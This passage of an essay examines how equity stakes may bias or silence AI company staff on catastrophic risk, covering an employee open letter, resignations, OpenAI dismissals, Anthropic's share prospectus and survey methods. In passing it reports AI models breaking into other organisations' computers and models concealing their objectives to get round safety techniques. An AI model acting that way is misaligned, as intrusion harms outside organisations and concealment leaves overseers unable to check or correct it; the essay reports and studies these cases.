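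The wording also makes it hard to tell what the signers believe, since someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent could have signed as readily as someone who put it at 50. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the drafters for leaving out the full scale of the danger, because this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the result "softpedaling". He thought the statement's opening, that a better future "is not guaranteed", was a very mild way to describe a dispute over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent.

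Seventy signers added public comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Many commenters blamed competition between companies and countries. Swante Scholz of Google was unusually direct about his employer, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely.

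### Who withheld their names, and who did not sign

Google's staff were the most likely to withhold their names, even though they had the least reason to fear for their equity, since their shares are easy to sell and less tied to AI. Fear for equity was therefore probably not the main reason for signing anonymously. A better explanation may be that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, while there is no record of Google doing so. That doesn't explain why Anthropic's staff withheld their names more often than OpenAI's. Some people may also have wanted to avoid attention online.

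Most employees did not sign. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures, which show that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date, and the count of Google signers may include people who work outside DeepMind.

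Anthropic had the highest share of signers, although its staff had perhaps the most to gain from a high valuation, with a stock market listing four months away. This doesn't show that equity has no effect, because Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI and its chief executive had signed. It is even harder to tell why other staff did not sign. They may have been afraid, disagreed with the statement, thought the US government was a poor choice for the job, or not seen the statement in time.

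### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. He resigned in early September and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

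Coxon had spent three years on AI research, mostly at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. In response to people who dismiss such warnings as marketing, he told Axios that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so he left with none and no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but if a $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, for example, the employee owns an eighth of it, or $500,000, after six months. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited the extra two months and then published the same post. Leaving when he did is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, though it is no evidence that he was right.

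He still had a financial interest because he had kept his equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. That equity could also have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he was harder on OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future.

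Coxon made his harshest criticism only as he left. He may have been holding it back, or he may have become more alarmed over the summer, when both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. His signature in July is consistent with either explanation.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

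These posts are better evidence against silence than the July statement is. Hubinger named his employer and wrote about one of its failings about ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. He does not seem to have lost his job over the post, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) still described him as an Anthropic safety researcher three weeks later. But both men led safety teams at a company whose chief executive says similar things. A junior engineer at a company with a less outspoken chief executive might feel less secure.

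### Do people speak once their money is safe?

If fear of losing equity keeps people quiet, they should tend to speak out soon after their shares vest or after they sell them. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". The vesting is a guess, and people who have worked somewhere for years also have more to criticise.

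The few people whose equity status is known do not fit the prediction well. Coxon left before vesting, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Todor Markov had a large part of his savings in OpenAI shares when he accused Altman of lying. The former OpenAI employee who went on to work at METR had sold all their equity but still felt unable to criticise AI companies outside a small circle.

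Four people are far too few to settle the matter, and they are not a representative sample. Journalists are much more likely to report that someone gave up a fortune to speak than that a researcher waited to collect their shares and then left politely, citing family reasons.

A proper test would need the dates when critics left and when their equity vested or they could sell it. It would also need the same dates for people who left without criticising anyone, because any employee who plans to quit has a reason to wait for the next vesting date. No such study has been published.

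### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to examine the incident for six days.

OpenAI told reporters that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An internal memo that the company shared with NPR included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

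The researchers called these reasons a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He wrote that he had never shared its intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

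METR declined to comment, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a real rule about information and enforce it most strictly against people it finds troublesome. Finding out would require knowing what OpenAI does when other employees break the same rule.

All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, and Wang coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. The signatures probably weren't the reason for the dismissals, since hundreds of colleagues, including the chief scientist, had also signed. Talking to outside investigators about a particular failure is much riskier for an employee than signing a general statement, and has less legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said on social media that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private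 safety groups and doubted that there should be one.

In a post that NPR quotes, Wang warned that OpenAI staff who voiced concerns or cooperated closely with safety organisations outside the company "could be next". A colleague with $10 million in unvested equity might once have put the chance of being fired for talking to METR at 1 per cent. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 3 per cent, the expected loss of equity rises from $100,000 to $300,000.

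The same colleague would also lose a salary, a team and perhaps their best chance ever to make a powerful AI system safer. Someone who does not care about money might keep quiet for that last reason alone. Because dismissal brings all these losses at once, an outsider who sees the colleague stop talking to METR cannot tell which one they feared, and the colleague may not know either.

If OpenAI staff with a lot of unvested equity and those with very little became equally cautious after the dismissals, equity was probably not the main reason. But there is no public record of how either group behaved, or of how much equity the three researchers lost.

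### The numbers people give

Surveys and interviews have produced estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, but they are hard to compare:

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25% | AI destroys humanity | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 10 to 20% | AI ends humanity | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
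| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | 5% (median) | Extinction or something similarly severe | Not stated |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |

Amodei's figure comes from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and Musk gave his in 2024. The 5 per cent comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey's typical respondent gave 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Karger and colleagues described the tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

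Hubinger's figure covers only one decade, so it means something very different from the similar figure of 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey. A 10 per cent risk in every decade until 2100 would give a total risk of about 54 per cent. He may well expect most of the danger in the next few years, in which case the total would be lower.

On these numbers, people with large stakes in AI companies are more worried than outsiders, which is the opposite of what one would expect if equity strongly pushed estimates down. But the comparison is poor, because the surveys date from 2022, when the best models could do far less, and their headline figures do not separate AI company staff from everyone else. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger also chose to give a number in public, which a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible has less reason to do. Amodei's stake might still have lowered his estimate, which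 could have been 40 per cent if he owned nothing.

Marks's claim about AI developers is more relevant to the question: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually have more equity, so this also counts against the idea that a bigger stake makes people less concerned. But he gave no figures, and equity at Anthropic depends heavily on when someone joined. People who worried about AI before it was common may also have joined early and been promoted since.

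No published study links individual employees' equity to their risk estimates. Companies do not disclose what ordinary employees own, and the surveys included no questions about it. Even Achiam, whose stake is partly public, gave no numerical risk estimate in his comment.

### A high estimate and a reason to keep building

Money could affect what staff believe about rivals, which interviewers don't usually ask about. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

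Suppose an Anthropic employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company keeps building and 25 per cent if it stops while its rivals continue. Continuing then seems to lower the risk by 5 percentage points. But if the correct figure for stopping is 15 per cent, continuing raises the risk by 5 points. In both cases, the employee can give a journalist the same alarming and accurate figure of 20 per cent.

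A financial stake gives this person a motive to overestimate the second number, which almost nobody asks them for. That number is also vaguer than the first, because it depends on what several rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. The experiments on wishful thinking suggest that it is most likely to shift answers to vague questions like this one. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, and the theory that a careful company should stay in front may be correct. But a high public estimate from a shareholder is much less reassuring than it first appears, because it doesn't include the belief behind the decision to continue.

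### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk factors at about 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Length alone is weak evidence about extinction risk, since those of the quantum computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400 words.

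According to the filing, advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and people "within our organization" share this concern. The passages Ortutay and Nolan quote give no probability or date. Amodei has been much more specific elsewhere. Besides his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, he warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

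Much of the risk section is about harm to the business. According to one passage, a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. According to another, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Risk sections are meant to cover such harm, but the focus on the business is odd when the risk is the end of humanity, because few shareholders would survive it.

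Some of the admissions are specific and unflattering. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also said that the models do a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. A company that wanted to hide such problems from investors would have left these passages out, though the threat of shareholder lawsuits is a strong reason to include them.

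Mowshowitz found a sharper contrast in the business plan. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Three months earlier, Amodei had signed a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun human control. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks everyone should slow down together and Anthropic must race until they do. An investor who read only the prospectus would still get a calmer picture of that race than someone who read the July statement and its comments.

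Amodei's beliefs probably did not change much between his September warning and the October filing, so a change of mind is a poor explanation for the difference in tone. It is possible that concerns were withheld, because a blunter document might have lowered the share price. But the difference may also come from how lawyers write. Semafor had already asked in September, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), how the lawyers would handle extinction as a risk factor, and lawyers tend to write that something "could" happen whether they think the chance is 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

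## How can insider estimates be corrected, and the pressure reduced?

If an AI company employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, readers cannot know what the employee would have said without equity. But they can try several assumptions about its effect and check whether any plausible one would change a decision. Companies could replace some of those assumptions with measurements and also reduce the pressure on staff directly.

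### Adjusting for shift

Suppose the employee sincerely believes the 5 per cent, and the reader suspects that equity has lowered the belief. One way to correct it is to turn the probability into odds, multiply the odds by a factor and turn the result back into a probability. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95. If p is the stated probability and k is the factor, the corrected probability is:

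kp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

Multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises a 5 per cent estimate to about 6.4 per cent, and multiplying them by 3 raises it to about 14 per cent. Multiplying the probability instead can give impossible answers for high estimates. Tripling 40 per cent, for example, gives 120 per cent, while tripling the odds gives 67 per cent.

No study shows what factor the odds given by AI company staff should be multiplied by, and the experiments on belief offer only a rough guide. In Spamann's classroom exercise, students acting as the government's lawyers had about 1.5 times the odds of predicting a government win that the judges had, and the judges had about 2.7 times the odds of the defendant's lawyers. Those students had no money at stake, so years of owning valuable shares could have a larger or smaller effect. Anna, the fictional employee whose shares lowered her estimate from 10 per cent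 to 2 per cent, would need a factor of about 5.4. Someone whose job has made them too alarmed would need a factor below 1.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how large a correction would change a decision. If a regulator would delay a model once the risk reached 10 per cent, an insider's estimate of 5 per cent would reach that threshold if its odds were multiplied by 2.1, which is well within the range found in the classroom. An estimate of 1 per cent would need a factor of 11. The regulator could therefore rely on the lower estimate with some confidence, at least with respect to shift, without knowing the exact factor.

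A larger survey of insiders averages out individual mistakes but does not correct a bias they share. If everyone's belief has shifted in the same direction, surveying 1,600 employees instead of 16 gives a more precise estimate with the same bias.

### Adjusting for silence

Silence affects which estimates the public hears. If half of a company's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and half put it at 20 per cent, the mean estimate across all staff is 11 per cent.

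If 80 per cent of the calmer group speak publicly but only 30 per cent of the worried group do, the public hears from 40 calm people and 15 worried ones. The mean of their estimates is (40 × 2 + 15 × 20) ÷ 55, or about 7 per cent. But calm people may see no reason to discuss the subject. If only 10 per cent of them speak, along with 50 per cent of the worried group, the mean is (5 × 2 + 25 × 20) ÷ 30, or 17 per cent.

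Silence can therefore bias the public average in either direction, depending on who speaks. In the second case, the average is too high even though half of the worried staff say nothing, perhaps out of fear. Even when insiders make alarming public statements, many of their colleagues may still be afraid to speak.

A reader who knew what share of each group had spoken could undo the bias by giving more weight to the quieter group. In the first case, each calm speaker would stand for 1.25 people and each worried speaker for 3.33, which brings the mean back to 11 per cent. Outsiders almost never know those shares. They may know how many people said nothing, though, and can work out what the mean would be if all the silent staff were calm or all were worried:

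| Who speaks | Mean heard | Mean if the silent are all calm | Mean if the silent are all worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 calm, 15 worried | 7% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| 5 calm, 25 worried | 17% | 6.5% | 19.1% |

Both ranges contain the true figure, but they are wide, and get wider as fewer people speak. About nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not sign "Pacing the Frontier". The method also assumes that people who speak give their real estimates, so it would fail with Ben, who believes the figure is 10 per cent but says it is 2 per cent.

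### Studies that would measure the effects

A company could ask all its staff for a risk estimate and choose at random who answers anonymously and who signs their name. The gap between the two groups' answers would measure how far staff withhold their real estimates, but not how far their equity has changed what they believe. This only works if staff trust the survey. If it also asks for their team, start date and equity, some may guess that their employer could identify them and keep withholding their real estimates, which would make the gap too small. Anonymity also protects people from embarrassment and from arguments with colleagues, so a gap would not prove that they were afraid of losing money.

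Researchers can partly overcome employees' distrust of a survey by having each of them privately flip a coin, answer "yes" on heads whatever they think, and answer truthfully on tails. Nobody can then tell from a "yes" what that employee thinks. Suppose the question is whether the next model is too dangerous to release, and 60 per cent say yes. About 50 per cent said so because of the coin. The other 10 per cent came from the half who answered truthfully, so about a fifth of that half think the model is too dangerous. This estimate is much less precise, however, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points for 100 respondents, compared with 8 for a direct question.

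If staff disagreed as widely as those in the imaginary company, a study comparing two groups would need about 20 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a threefold difference between them, and about 360 in each to detect a 1.3-fold difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough staff for either study. A survey of 16 people could easily miss even a threefold difference.

Asking the same people to estimate the risk before and after their equity vests, or before and after they sell it, would control for differences in personality and background. The vesting comparison would test whether fear of losing shares by leaving affects their estimates, and the sale comparison would test whether a financial interest in the share price does. But employees know their vesting dates years ahead, so that fear may ease early, and AI news between the two surveys could change everyone's estimates. Comparing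 people whose shares vest this month with colleagues whose shares vest next month would control for the news.

Sales are harder to study because people choose whether to sell, and someone may sell because they have just become alarmed. A small sale is also a weak test, since the seller keeps most of their stake. According to Novaknown's figures, Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.4 per cent of their shares at the listing.

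The ideal test of whether unvested equity affects staff's risk estimates would be a change in vesting that nobody expected or chose. An American accounting rule came close to providing one. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 companies that suddenly removed the vesting periods on stock options because of the rule. The rule's start date depended on each company's financial year-end, so the timing was almost random. The paper examined whether chief executives left, but a similar event at AI companies could show whether staff changed their risk estimates. Such events are rare, and a company would be unlikely to create one by speeding up vesting for randomly chosen employees.

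Comparing people who have left with people who have stayed is easier, since leavers no longer have a job to lose. But some people leave because they are alarmed, so leavers would probably give higher risk estimates even if money had no effect. Many also still own shares, some have joined competitors, and their knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date. Asking all employees for their estimates, then asking again after some have left, would help to show whether leavers changed their minds or already differed from those who stayed.

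Staff whose shares' value depends on many businesses, such as those at Google DeepMind, could also serve as a comparison. If equity lowers risk estimates, DeepMind staff should give higher risk estimates than Anthropic staff in similar jobs. But the two employers differ in many other ways, including whom they attract and what their leaders say about risk, and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. A single company could run a cleaner test by randomly offering some new recruits a broad investment fund instead of its own shares. Those recruits would still have some stake in AI, because a fund that follows the whole stock market owns AI companies too.

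### Does it help to disclose a stake?

A risk report could state how much equity each of its writers owns, so that readers could adjust for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that such disclosure can backfire. Their experiment, which Cain described in a doctoral dissertation, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it contained between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

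Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with these conflicted advisers received a note about the arrangement in large bold type. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and could earn up to $2 if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

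| What the adviser was paid for | Private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, their advice exceeded their private estimates by about $7, more than twice as much as without disclosure. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was close to the true value only because the students tended to underestimate what the jars were worth. Individual guesses varied widely, and estimators who knew about the conflict made the largest errors and earned the least.

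The advisers' private estimates differed so little that chance could explain the gaps. Disclosure mainly changed what advisers said. They may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

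Sah then repeated the main adviser experiment from that paper, in which people estimated house prices. Disclosure again made the advice more biased, but it had little or no detectable effect on recipients' estimates. When Sah combined the original and new results, however, disclosure left recipients with less money. In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found in six experiments that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more pressure to follow it.

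Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when advisers have a reputation to protect and their audience learns the right answer, or when the audience can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch advisers lying. Cain is defending his own result, but Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, give him some support by reporting that disclosure can make advice worse even when advisers care about their reputations. The reply also applies well to AI risk, because nobody can show that a researcher who put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent was lying.

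Disclosure could still be worthwhile at AI companies. Most readers of a risk report already know that its writers own shares, so disclosure would mainly tell them the amounts. They also aren't dealing in person with an adviser they might not want to offend. A company could protect its staff's privacy by publishing amounts in broad bands, such as "$1 million to $10 million". If it also collected their risk estimates, researchers could check whether people with larger stakes give lower estimates. The greater danger, which Cain and Banker raise, is that a company discloses a conflict and then feels no need to remove it.

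### Making it safer to speak

Dropping non-disparagement clauses deals with silence more directly, and is especially useful because the law protects only certain kinds of warning. A release works best if the company signs it and it covers former staff and every subject. The company could still use confidentiality agreements to protect its secrets and defamation law to deal with lies, but it would have to tolerate unfair, legal criticism. Staff could still lose unvested equity or a career by speaking, and a release does nothing about shift.

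Equal rights to sell shares reduce the company's power over people who have left. Fortune (2024) reports that in June 2024 OpenAI changed its policy so that current and former employees could take part equally in its yearly tender offers. People who had joined competitors would no longer face exclusion, and OpenAI promised not to force anyone to sell their equity back at the company's own "fair market value". But if staff wanted to sell more shares than investors would buy, current employees would come first, according to Newsio (2024).

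That happened within six months, when SoftBank would buy only four-fifths of the stock on offer and OpenAI gave current employees priority. OpenAI could instead have cut every seller's sale by a fifth, so that anyone who wanted to sell $10 million of stock would have sold $8 million.

Preset trading plans, which fix the timing and size of sales in advance, can also help staff judge risk by making it safer to share information with them. The simplest way for a listed company to guard against staff trading on secrets is to tell them less, but an engineer who never sees a worrying test result cannot form a sound view of it, however independent their finances are. According to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese report based on The Information, Anthropic considered such plans for all staff partly because it wanted to keep sharing information freely inside the company.

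Selling shares regularly also shrinks an employee's stake over time, though someone who suddenly becomes alarmed may have to speak out while they still own some.

### Letting people without equity decide

Recusal means that someone with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. A judge who owns shares in a company can hand that company's case to another judge, but an AI company that barred every shareholder from its safety decisions would exclude nearly everyone who understands its models.

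A company could pay the small group who write and check its risk reports entirely in cash. Fifty assessors at $2 million each would cost $100 million a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, so this would take less than 0.1 per cent of that money each year. Cash-only pay would be easiest to introduce for new recruits, because existing staff would have to dispose of shares that are mostly still locked up. If their contracts also guaranteed several years' pay after dismissal, assessors would have much less to fear from delivering bad news.

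Paying insiders in cash instead of equity would not make them neutral, since the advisers in Moore's study gave biased private valuations even when they were paid a flat fee. Requiring each assessor to write down the strongest evidence against their own conclusion might help, as it did for the students in Babcock's study.

Anthropic has put people without equity at the top of its structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of them filled, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic says they take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service.

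The trustees have little direct involvement in decisions to release models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose, and even the directors normally learn of a release decision only after it has been made.

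The directors the trust chooses may also own shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The shares Liddell bought in the listing may be a small part of his wealth, but Anthropic's policy would bar an outside reviewer with the same shares from assessing its risk reports. The company could extend this rule to the committee without losing any technical staff.

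People with equity can also overrule the trustees. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trust, and that the size of this majority would increase over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Shareholders reasonably want some protection from trustees who might use their money foolishly. But in a dispute over whether to delay a very profitable model, the people with the most to gain from releasing it could make the final decision.

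Trustees without equity still depend on staff with equity for most of what they know. If equity has already shifted the staff's judgment and made a risk report too reassuring, even an honest trustee may approve it. The trustees' financial independence would be more useful if they had the right to hire their own technical experts and to question staff without managers present.

### What it costs in hiring and staff retention

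Slow vesting helps keep people in their jobs. When companies removed vesting periods in response to the accounting rule that Jochem and colleagues studied, chief executives could keep 33 per cent more of their options when they left, and the share who left voluntarily rose from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Ordinary engineers may respond less strongly, but an AI company that let all equity vest at once should expect to lose some people it wants to keep.

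Some of those departures could make the company less safe. Safety researchers are scarce, and if the most worried ones leave first, their less worried colleagues will write the next risk report. Paying assessors only in cash could have a similar effect on hiring, because a researcher who expects the shares to rise tenfold would want a very large salary to give them up. The people who accept might care less about money, which would be useful, or might have no better offer.

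Faster vesting can also tempt executives to think short-term. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that after the same accounting change, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and then sold more of their equity. An executive at an AI company could similarly rush out a model, or cut spending on safety research, shortly before selling.

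A company could let equity vest quickly but make senior executives wait several years to sell it. They could then resign or speak out without forfeiting anything, and they would gain little from a brief jump in the share price. But they would remain large shareholders until they could sell, so they would still have the same financial reason to believe that the company's models are safe.
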